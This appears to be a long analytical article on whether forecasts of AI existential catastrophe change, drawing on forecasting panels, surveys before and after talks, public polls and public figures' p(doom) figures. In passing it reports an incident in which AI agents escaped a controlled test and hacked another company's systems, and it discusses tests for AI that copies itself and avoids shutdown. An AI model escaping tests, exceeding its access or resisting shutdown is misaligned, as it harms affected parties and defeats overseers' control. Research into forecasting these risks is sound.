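| When one of these outcomes first becomes true | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
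|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the probability of such an outcome within a thousand years, which was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Part of the earlier disagreement was therefore about timing. The groups gave similar probabilities, 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

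The skeptics' estimate of 7.6% for bad outcomes before 2100 is more than sixty times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The two estimates are consistent because bad outcomes include disasters that humanity could survive and recover from. A reporter could truthfully quote either as the skeptics' view of the danger from AI this century.

The skeptics' medians in the table add up to 109.6%, although the four possibilities can't overlap. This could happen even if each skeptic's answers added up to 100%, because the median answer to each question may come from a different skeptic.

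### What would change their minds

One of the most informative cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group's median probability for this was 25% and the skeptics' was 1%. Such a finding would raise the median estimate of existential catastrophe from 22.9% to 30.5% among the concerned and from 0.1% to 0.25% among the skeptics. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

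Rosenberg and colleagues point out that skeptics can expect only small changes in their forecasts, because there is a limit to how far a low estimate can be expected to rise. One skeptic ran into this limit during the project. This person started at 0.000001% but estimated about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upward. They concluded that the forecast might already be too low and multiplied it by ten. Later they multiplied it by ten again, admitting that there was "very little in the way of logic" behind the second change. The first increase is the kind of correction the martingale property calls for, but the second suggests that this person had no settled view of the estimate's order of magnitude.

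Some individuals expected their estimates to change much more than the medians suggest. Two skeptics, at 0.02% and 0.5%, said they would rise to 5% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. A concerned participant at 60% said they would drop to 3% on the same finding. This participant thought testers would be unwise to let a truly dangerous system demonstrate such abilities, so a successful demonstration would probably mean the system was safe.

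Participants disagreed even more about the effect of rapid economic growth, defined as annual output exceeding its previous peak by more than 15% by 2070. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. One concerned participant gave catastrophe a 60% chance with the growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that AI powerful enough to transform the economy would also be powerful enough to cause a disaster. Another gave 1% with the growth and 19.8% without it. The definition counted only production under human control, so this participant took the growth as a sign that people had learned to control AI. If such growth occurred, it would be consistent for the first participant to become more worried and the second less.

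### When a condition comes true

Conditional forecasts allow a stricter test of stability. If someone says she would put the risk at 5% after a certain discovery, researchers can wait for the discovery and ask her again. An answer of 0.5% would mean that something else had changed her mind, that she had predicted her own reaction poorly, or that she hadn't updated by conditionalization.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for estimates of AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the XPT's participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Those scores measure how well participants predicted events, not how well they predicted their own reactions to them. For example, the median superforecaster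 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Unless a forecaster said beforehand how such an early success would affect their estimate of extinction risk, there is no prediction to compare with their present estimate.

Most of the cruxes from the 2023 collaboration resolve by 2030, and the participants' answers imply what their estimates should be then. The skeptic at 0.5% gave a 3.5% chance that evaluators would discover dangerous abilities. If they don't by the deadline, the formula above puts this person's new estimate at about 0.34%. The concerned participant at 60% gave the discovery a 6% chance, so if it doesn't happen, that estimate should rise to about 64%.

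By 2030, however, participants will have learned many other things about AI, any of which could justify a different estimate. One concerned participant had already gone from 60% to 30% by the end of the project. Participants will also know how a condition came true, which may not be how they had imagined it. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who considers AI dangerous may imagine a system resisting a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine one that only technically meets the criteria. To tell whether participants failed to update as they had predicted or responded reasonably to other news, researchers would need to ask for the conditional forecast again shortly before the condition is resolved, and for the new estimate soon afterward.

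## Panels that ask the same people again

To measure how much a person's estimate changes over time, researchers have to ask that person the same question again and link the two answers. A study that does this is called a matched panel. One example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the XPT's organizers started in 2025. Only the last two of the five sets of repeated answers in the table are about the probability of catastrophe.

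| Panel | Time between answers | People | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers from the 2016 ESPAI | About 3 years | 49 | When AI will reach human level |
| Researchers from the 2016 ESPAI | About 3 years | 68 | How good or bad human-level AI will be |
| LEAP | About 9 months | 264 | How much AI will change society by 2040 |
| XPT | Up to 4 months | 169 | Catastrophe and extinction |
| Skeptics and concerned participants, 2023 | Up to 2 months | 22 | Existential catastrophe |

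### AI researchers in 2016 and 2019

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe the panel with the longest gap between surveys. In late 2019 they contacted all 352 researchers who had answered the 2016 ESPAI survey, and 84 replied. They could match 49 people's forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task to the same people's 2016 forecasts. Each person answered in the same format both times, naming either years or probabilities.

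The combined forecast for a 50% chance of such machines moved from 2062 to 2076. Chance alone would produce a shift that large about one time in ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results suggest stable forecasts, but a panel of 49 people could easily miss a large change, and they acknowledge that the panel's size makes changes within individuals hard to test.

The two formats gave different results.

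| Who answered | Question | 2016 median | 2019 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 people naming years | Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| 27 people naming years | Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| 27 people naming years | Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| 22 people naming probabilities | Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| 22 people naming probabilities | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
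| 22 people naming probabilities | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The medians of those who named probabilities fell by half or more, and a test on the paired answers suggests the drop was probably not due to chance (*p* = 0.03). The same test found no clear change among those who named years (*p* = 0.86).

People who give the same number twice don't always hold the same belief, though. Someone who answered "20 years" in both surveys had moved their forecast for human-level AI from 2036 to 2039. A person whose beliefs hadn't changed should have given slightly higher probabilities in 2019, because each period ended three years later. A question about extinction "within the next 100 years" has the same problem, although three years matter less over a century.

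The mean number of years until a 90% chance fell from 11,315 to 625, so at least one of the 27 people must have shortened their answer by more than 10,000 years. Because the median hardly moved, a few people probably account for nearly all of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues also asked panel members again about specific achievements, such as writing a bestselling novel. Few people answered about each one, and for each of seven achievements only one person gave probabilities, so the published "averages" are that person's own answers. The table gives these probabilities for a ten-year period. Some rows may come from the same person, since each panel member answered about several achievements.

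| Achievement | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 0% | 25% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 0% | 10% |
| Handle phone banking as well as human staff | 1% | 10% |
| Compose a song that reaches the US Top 40 | 20% | 10% |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 20% | 60% |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 75% | 99% |
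| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 90% | 99% |

The 2019 deadline was three years later, which justifies some increase. But the 2019 question was also stricter, because it required somebody to have reached the milestone publicly, while the 2016 question required only that a leading laboratory could reach it within a year if it tried. This could explain the lower figure for the song.

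It can't explain the answers about sorting images. In 2016, this person gave a 0% chance that a laboratory would be able to do it by 2026. In 2019, they gave a 10% chance that somebody would do it publicly within a year. Someone who updates by conditionalization can never raise a probability from 0%, so either the 0% stood for a small probability or the person had ruled out something they later considered possible.

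In 2016, the translation question asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, and this person answered 20%, 40% and 80%. In 2019, it asked about 1, 5 and 10 years, and they answered 20%, 40% and 60%. They may have become much more optimistic because AI had made a lot of progress with language in between. Or they may have started each row of boxes at 20% and gone up in round numbers, without thinking much about the dates.

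### How individual changes cancel out

The question in this panel that came closest to asking about catastrophe was from ESPAI. It asked people how likely each of five long-run impacts of human-level AI was, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Zhang and colleagues scored each person's answer by giving the five outcomes values from +2 to −2 and weighting each value by the probability the person gave it. Among the 68 people who answered in both years, the average score was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019.

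Individuals' scores changed far more than that. The standard errors that Zhang and colleagues report imply that the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.76. Moving 19 percentage points of probability from "extremely bad" to "extremely good" changes a person's score by that much. If the scores were about equally spread out in both years, the correlation between researchers' 2016 and 2019 scores was roughly 0.4, and the 2016 scores would explain less than a fifth of the variation in the 2019 scores.

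This measures test-retest reliability, but over a long interval and for a score that combines all five outcomes. Someone who moved ten points from "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad" and another ten to "extremely good" would keep the same score despite being much more worried about extinction.

LEAP's repeated question shows the same kind of cancellation. It uses forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists gave the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would be at each level, first in the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected levels for people who answered both times.

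| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The first two groups together had 264 members. The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

The 74% figure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because one level is a wide band, five times the experts' average change. In 2025, the average expert and the average member of the public were only 0.68 levels apart, so a person could have moved from the public's average view to the experts' and still counted among the 74%. To move a full level, a panelist would have to make a large change, for example shifting half of their probability up two levels, from the level of credit cards to that of agriculture.

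The larger changes mostly cancel out in the averages. Of all participants, 26% moved by more than one level, with 15% rising and 11% falling. If each of them had moved by exactly 1.5 levels, together they would have raised the overall average by only 0.06 levels. But the average size of a change, ignoring direction, would have been more than 0.26 levels even if nobody else had changed, which is already more than the experts' average rise.

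The share of matched experts who thought AI would most likely reach electricity's level rose from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of the matched experts changed their most likely level. Some of these changes may have been small, though. A panelist who went from 41% on level 7 and 39% on level 8 to 39% and 41% would have a different most likely level but nearly the same beliefs.

The scale also measures only the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad. AI could reach level 10 by ending most diseases or by ending humanity. A panelist's expected level or their worry about catastrophe could therefore rise without the other rising.

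### Repeated forecasts of catastrophe

The XPT was a matched panel, in which the same participants forecast extinction and catastrophe at several stages. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few of them changed their minds, even among the most active. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) describes "minimal convergence of beliefs".

However, individuals' estimates can change a lot even when two groups fail to converge. If half of the superforecasters had doubled their estimates and the other half had halved theirs, the group might have been no closer to the experts than before.

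Dropout from the tournament could also affect this comparison. One reader of the institute's announcement put the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If skeptical experts were more likely to leave, the median estimate among those who remained would rise even if nobody changed their mind.

Participants who replied to the announcement gave several reasons why people didn't change their views. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback. By then, they had forgotten most of their reasoning and could rely only on their notes. Another doubted that written comments exchanged days apart suited such complicated subjects, and would have preferred calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

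The notes may also have made forecasts look more stable, because participants could look up their earlier numbers and repeat them.

Discussion did move forecasts on at least one question, about AI computing in 2030. The experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose slightly. One commenter thought the experts' forecasts were too low even before they fell. The two groups' closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean that their forecasts became more accurate.

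One participant later wrote that they had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% during the tournament and would now say "probably in the 30s". This is only an anecdote, and the two numbers may come from different methods, because the person hadn't built a model for the new one. The change is also well within the limits of rational updating, which allow someone at 22% to assign up to a 63% chance to reaching 35% at some point.

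The 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned participants provides better evidence about individuals. Each group's median changed by only about a fifth, but one skeptic's estimate rose a hundredfold and one concerned participant's halved. All the participants had spent weeks discussing the subject and seen new arguments, so these changes weren't necessarily noise.

### Why repeated surveys of different people can't settle it

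A repeated cross-section is a survey that puts the same questions to new people each time. ESPAI is the best-known example for AI risk. The table lists medians from its rounds and from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, which sampled a similar population. "Extinction" refers to ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment, which has no time limit.

| Survey | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
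| 2016 | "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 5% |
| 2019 | "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 2% |
| 2022 | Extinction | 5% |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 5% |
| 2023 | Extinction | 5% |
| December 2024 | Extinction | 10% |

The medians in the last column are steady for years, apart from a dip in 2019, and then double, but they don't show how any one researcher's estimate changed. The extinction median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but large rises and falls in individual estimates could have canceled out, as they did in LEAP.

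Answers cluster at round numbers, so the doubling in December 2024 also reflects a fairly small shift in responses. Across all three versions of the extinction question, the share of respondents answering 10% or more rose only from about 47% in 2023 to 51%.

With more than a thousand respondents in each round, that shift is unlikely to be chance alone. But it could have come from individuals becoming more worried, worried people being more willing to answer, or new researchers entering the field with higher estimates.

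Between 2016 and 2019, the forecast date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved by 14 years among the 49 people who answered both surveys, but by two years between two mostly different groups. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2018. This group's combined forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 for everyone who had answered in 2016. The group was also given a definition that was slightly easier to meet, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks rather than all of them.

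Data cleaning can make answers to a one-time survey look more consistent than they were. Zhang and colleagues excluded 12 of the roughly 310 newly contacted people who answered the forecasting questions (about 4%) from the combined forecast. These 12 had contradicted themselves within a single questionnaire by giving probabilities that didn't rise with time as the rules require.

### News and noise between the two answers

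When a panel's waves are months apart, people learn things in between, so changes in their answers reflect both news and noise. LEAP's panelists answered the question about AI's impact for the second time in the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11. METR measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time the task takes a human expert. The figure was about 1.5 hours when the wave opened, and on May 8 METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. The median expert in the same wave expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026.

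Panelists who answered in the last few days could therefore have known something important that the others didn't. Someone who raised their forecast after reading about the result may have updated sensibly. This kind of news doesn't as easily explain why 11% lowered their expected level by more than one, but some of them may have seen evidence that companies were adopting AI slowly, or thought harder the second time.

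The correlation of roughly 0.4 among AI researchers is just as ambiguous, because there are only two answers per person. The researchers might all have precisely reported their opinions in 2016 and then changed them over three eventful years. Or their opinions might never have changed, in which case more than half of the variation in their answers was noise.

Zhang and colleagues recommend following larger groups of researchers for longer than three years. That would better show how opinions develop as AI improves, but it would also leave more time for news between answers. Measuring noise requires asking people again after a much shorter interval, such as later the same day.

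## Estimates before and after an argument or event

In most panels, months or years passed between the two answers, which made it hard to tell whether a change reflected news or random variation in people's answers. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking people for an estimate, presenting an argument or a news item, and asking again within minutes or about an hour. They then know what participants learned in between. But participants may remember their first answer or guess which way the researchers expect it to change.

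### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, describes a study conducted on March 11, 2026, at an event where Soares himself was the speaker. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, such as that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human data.

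Audience members answered the same anonymous survey before and after. For the main question, adapted from ESPAI, they estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Of about 180 attendees, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

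The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 29 of the 35 changes would be rises only about one time in 17,000.

The ranges make individual changes hard to measure. A move from 41% to 59% counts as no change, while a move from 59% to 61% counts as a 20-point rise.

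People who had known less about the subject moved more.

| Earlier exposure to arguments about AI risk | People | Rose | Stayed | Fell | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The table omits the one person who had heard nothing, whose estimate also rose. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

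Conditionalization would produce this pattern if the arguments were familiar to experts but new to everyone else. But people without a settled opinion may also be easier to sway with a bad argument. The survey also asked about earlier exposure only after the event, so some people who had just changed their minds may have decided that they hadn't known much before.

Before the talk, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates. Afterward, those who had known least tended to give the highest estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a one-time survey of AI experts, found the reverse, with the experts least familiar with AI safety also the least concerned. Unlike those experts, everyone in the talk's audience had chosen to attend an evening talk arguing that AI could kill everyone.

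Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share of people who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29), which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. Social pressure could also raise both estimates and confidence, since people may feel surer of an opinion when everyone around them seems to share it.

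No comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk, so it's unclear how many of the 35 people would have changed their answers anyway. As a rough guess, if all six falls were due to chance, and chance raises answers as often as it lowers them, then about six of the rises were also due to chance and the event caused the other 23. Chance may have caused more of the rises if the talk stopped some people from lowering their answers, or fewer if Kestin's counterarguments persuaded some of the six people whose answers fell.

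Even some of the 23 may have changed their answers because of social pressure. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous polling can reduce this pressure but not eliminate it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk hadn't impressed them, the matched group was more receptive than the audience as a whole.

### How much evidence an hour can supply

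Conditionalization implies a rule for how strong the evidence must be to justify a change from *p* to *p′*:

*p′*/(1 − *p′*) = likelihood ratio × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe will happen than if it won't. An increase from 50.5% to 56.9% raises the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) from 1.02 to 1.32, which corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

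| Change in estimate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 50.5% to 56.9% (the Harvard means) | 1.3 |
| 5% to 10% | 2.1 |
| 50% to 70% (middle range to the next) | 2.3 |
| 70% to 87.5% (one range higher again) | 3.0 |
| 2.5% to 12.5% (lowest range to the next) | 5.6 |

Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. It measures how strongly the 29 rises and six falls suggest that the audience's estimates tended to rise, and is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

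The talk is weak evidence, because Soares would have argued that AI is dangerous whether or not he was right. An attendee can learn more from how well his case holds up under questioning. Suppose she starts at 50% and thinks the case has a 65% chance of holding up if catastrophe is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't. If it holds up, the likelihood ratio is 65/50, or 1.3, and her estimate should rise to about 57%. So an attendee could reasonably change her estimate by the average amount after an hour, at least if she hadn't heard the arguments before.

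The individual changes are harder to justify, because a skilled speaker can probably make a persuasive case whether or not the world is headed for catastrophe. Most people stayed in the same range, and those who moved up rose by a little more than one range on average. To justify a rise of that size in the middle of the scale, someone would need to consider what they heard that evening more than twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who went from the lowest range to the next would need to consider it more than five times as likely.

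The attendee should also have been prepared to become less worried. If Soares's case had failed under questioning, her likelihood ratio would have been 35/50, or 0.7, and her estimate should have dropped to about 41%. Before the talk, her expected estimate across the two possibilities was 50%, consistent with the rule that a person's expected change should be zero. The audience's estimates moved mostly upward, but that doesn't break the rule, because everyone heard the same talk and it may have gone better than they expected.

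To find out whether audiences overreact, researchers would need to survey people at many talks, including some by speakers who think the risk is small. If people nearly always left agreeing more with the speaker, they could predict which way their estimates would move from the speaker's views alone, and a rational person would make that change before the talk.

Kestin and Soares report no follow-up survey to show whether the Harvard changes lasted, and they collected no personally identifiable information, so it would be hard to find the same 89 people again. If a survey a month later had found the newcomers back at their original ranges, and they had heard no new counterarguments, the evening had probably affected their mood or willingness to agree more than their beliefs. If they had stayed at their new ranges, they had more likely learned something, although some might simply remember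 their last answer. Researchers would also need to survey people who hadn't attended, to account for the effect of a month of news.

### Short written arguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* comes closer to having a comparison group. Across four polls, about 570 members of the American public estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again. AI Impacts describes the project as small and scrappy, without careful analysis or error checking.

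In AI Impacts' first poll, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them, and 12 didn't change them. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people, in which 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate in the main poll rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

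The counterarguments probably caused much of this reversal, but AI Impacts compared separate polls, and the first was small. Kestin also raised counterarguments at Harvard, yet most of the people whose views shifted there became more worried. One difference is that Soares could answer Kestin, while the people in the first poll read the objections last and saw no reply. One reader suggested adding a response to each counterargument to see whether opinion would change direction again.

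The average estimate before reading was 24%, so an increase of 1.3 points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07. It isn't certain that the arguments had any effect. If exactly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered theirs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 7% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. Participants read that it showed how AI might threaten humanity, but it only claimed that AI could contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates and third from the top for being compelling, and its overall results were similar to those of the real arguments. If people react almost the same way to an irrelevant paragraph as to a relevant one, something other than the argument's content must cause many of the changes in their estimates.

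Because 15% of participants lowered their estimates, the same reasoning as for Harvard suggests that chance could account for about 15 of the 20 percentage points of rises, leaving only five for the arguments. This probably overstates the noise, since some people may have lowered their estimates because they expected a better argument. But one participant who rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling still went from 26% to 0%.

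The results also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider, or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%.

People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. Nathan Young, who worked on the study, thinks the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The lowest option at Harvard was "under 5%", so splitting it into smaller ranges might have lowered the estimates there too.

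Sliders produced more changes in both directions. AI Impacts points out that it's hard to return a slider to exactly the same place without remembering the number, so some of these changes may reflect imprecise placement rather than a change of mind. People changed their answers about as often with buttons as with typed numbers, which is surprising because a small change in an estimate usually stays within one button's range.

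AI Impacts expected some arguments to do badly at raising estimates, such as one about AI systems being black boxes, and most of those did. But the argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader noted that it gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimates. People who started above 5% may have moved toward that number because of anchoring, though the move would also be reasonable if they trusted the experts more than themselves.

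### News articles and videos

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of existential risk from AI, tested seven news items on 350 Americans. Each participant estimated the likelihood of human extinction from AI before and after seeing one of the items. The average estimate rose in all seven groups of 50.

| News item | Rise in the average estimate, in points |
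|---|---|
| *Time* article by Yudkowsky | 11 |
| CNBC | 9 |
| CNN | 9 |
| *The Economist* | about 8 |
| Fox News video | about 8 |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 |
| Fox News article | about 4 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more influence. But two articles in the same magazine produced the largest rise and one of the smallest, so the outlet's reputation can't fully explain the differences. With only 50 people in each group, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

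Medians rose least for CNN, both Fox News items and the second *Time* article. For CNN and the Fox News video in particular, a few large jumps may have produced much of the rise in the average.

These rises are much larger than the 1.3 points in AI Impacts' main poll. A full article or video contains more evidence than a short argument, and it may also carry more authority because it names worried scientists. But participants could easily see that the researchers wanted to know whether the item had alarmed them. The Observatory also had no control item like the argument about music, and it measured only short-term effects.

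### Polls around the launch of ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026

News events affect far more people than a lecture or an online experiment, but the published polls around them report totals from separate surveys rather than following individuals. Most of these polls measure concern or awareness, not probability estimates.

The longest of these series, from Pew Research Center (2026), is about general concern. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether AI's growing role in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share saying so was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, and 52% in August 2023. Between those polls, OpenAI released GPT-4 and many leading AI scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. The poll can't show which of these mattered most, or whether people were thinking of catastrophe.

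The total was 52% again in June 2026, but opinion within each party had changed a lot. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. If nobody had switched parties or entered or left the population, at least a tenth of each party would have had to change their answer. Pew draws on a standing panel, so it may have asked some people more than once, but its published totals don't show whether individuals changed their answers.

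Answers to the question about AI ending the human race show a similar split. In spring 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about this. MarketingProfs reports a figure of 36% in YouGov's late 2024 poll, and YouGov found that concern rose after March 2025. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

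Both groups lived through the same developments in AI, so those developments alone don't easily explain why only one group became more worried. The groups may have followed different news or had different expectations of how the government would handle AI. Some people may also have answered as they thought others on their side would.

Public worry about AI can also fall and then rise again. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The people who worried in 2026 may not be the same people who worried in 2023.

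In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger of extinction, and major AI companies called for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20. In that poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news about a slowdown, and 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, chance alone would produce a difference that big about one time in eight.

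Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a larger change. Since December 2022, the organization has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI was 7% at first, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The last two surveys each had about 300 respondents, so the ten-point rise between them is unlikely to be chance. But the Observatory didn't run a survey just before the summer's incidents, so the rise may have started before them.

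Mentioning AI is also different from thinking it likely to cause extinction, and people can give a substantial probability to a danger they don't think of unprompted. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked Britons a similar open question in 2024, and 9% mentioned AI. When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes in 2023, 17% picked AI. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey in the United States found a median estimate of about 15% for the chance of extinction from AI.

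Polls in 2026 asked about AI risk with very different thresholds, so comparing them could create the appearance of a huge surge. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely in a poll that ended on June 3. In mid-September, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share concerned about a potential threat to human survival at 73%. Someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 10% all summer could truthfully have answered no to the first question and yes to the other two.

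Some pollsters ask people whether the news changed their behaviour. In an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Such answers depend on people correctly remembering what they did before and why they changed, and they provide little evidence of how people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe changed.

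No published study seems to have asked the same people for a probability of AI catastrophe shortly before and after a major news event, though a search could have missed one. Researchers can't schedule such events, but if they surveyed a panel frequently, a survey would sometimes fall just before one. They could then survey the panel again within days, check who had heard the news, and compare those who had with those who hadn't.

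Judging whether someone was right to change her estimate also requires knowing what she had expected. The escape of OpenAI's agents would justify raising an estimate from 5% to 10% only if she considered such an incident about twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who thought incidents like this would happen in either world should hardly change her estimate, even if the news frightened her.

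## What public figures have said on different occasions

Most people who have heard an estimate of AI catastrophe heard it in an interview, a podcast or a social media post. Some researchers and company heads have given several over the years, but two estimates from the same person may be answers to different questions, because interviewers choose their own wording and speakers often don't specify the event, the time span or the conditions. A difference between the two may therefore not reflect a change in the person's view.

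In the table, "undated" means that reporters repeat the figure without saying when the speaker gave it.

| Speaker | Date and occasion | Figure | Event | Time span and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate in physics for work on machine learning | 2023 | about 10% | AI destroys humanity | none reported |
| Hinton | June 2024, questions at METR | more than 50% | existential threat | his own impression |
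| Hinton | June 2024, same session | 10–20% | existential threat | after weighing other people's views |
| Hinton | December 2024, BBC radio | 10–20% | extinction | 30 years |
| Hinton | August 2026, CNN | 10–20% | p(doom) | none reported |
| Hinton | September 2026, BBC Newsnight | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Hinton | October 2026, *The Guardian* | 10–20% | extinction | the next few decades |
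| Elon Musk, head of xAI | undated | about 20% | p(doom) | none reported |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | undated | 10–25% | catastrophic outcome | none reported |
| Amodei | September 2025, Axios | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | July 2023, ABC News | about 20% | it "turns out catastrophic" | none reported |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023, podcast | 50% | doom | shortly after human-level AI |
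| Christiano | April 2023, same podcast | 10–20% | takeover, with many or most humans dead | none reported |
| Christiano | April 2023, post | 46% | irreversibly damaged future | within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Christiano | April 2023, same post | 22% | AI takeover | realistic efforts to prevent it |
| Christiano | November 2026, lectures | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | if people build AI as fast as they can |
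| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | undated | 99.99% | p(doom) | none reported |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | August 2025, interview | 12% | p(doom) | none reported |
| Buterin | August 2025, same interview | at least 9% | extinction | by 2050 |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | about 2021 | about 20% | p(doom) | none reported |
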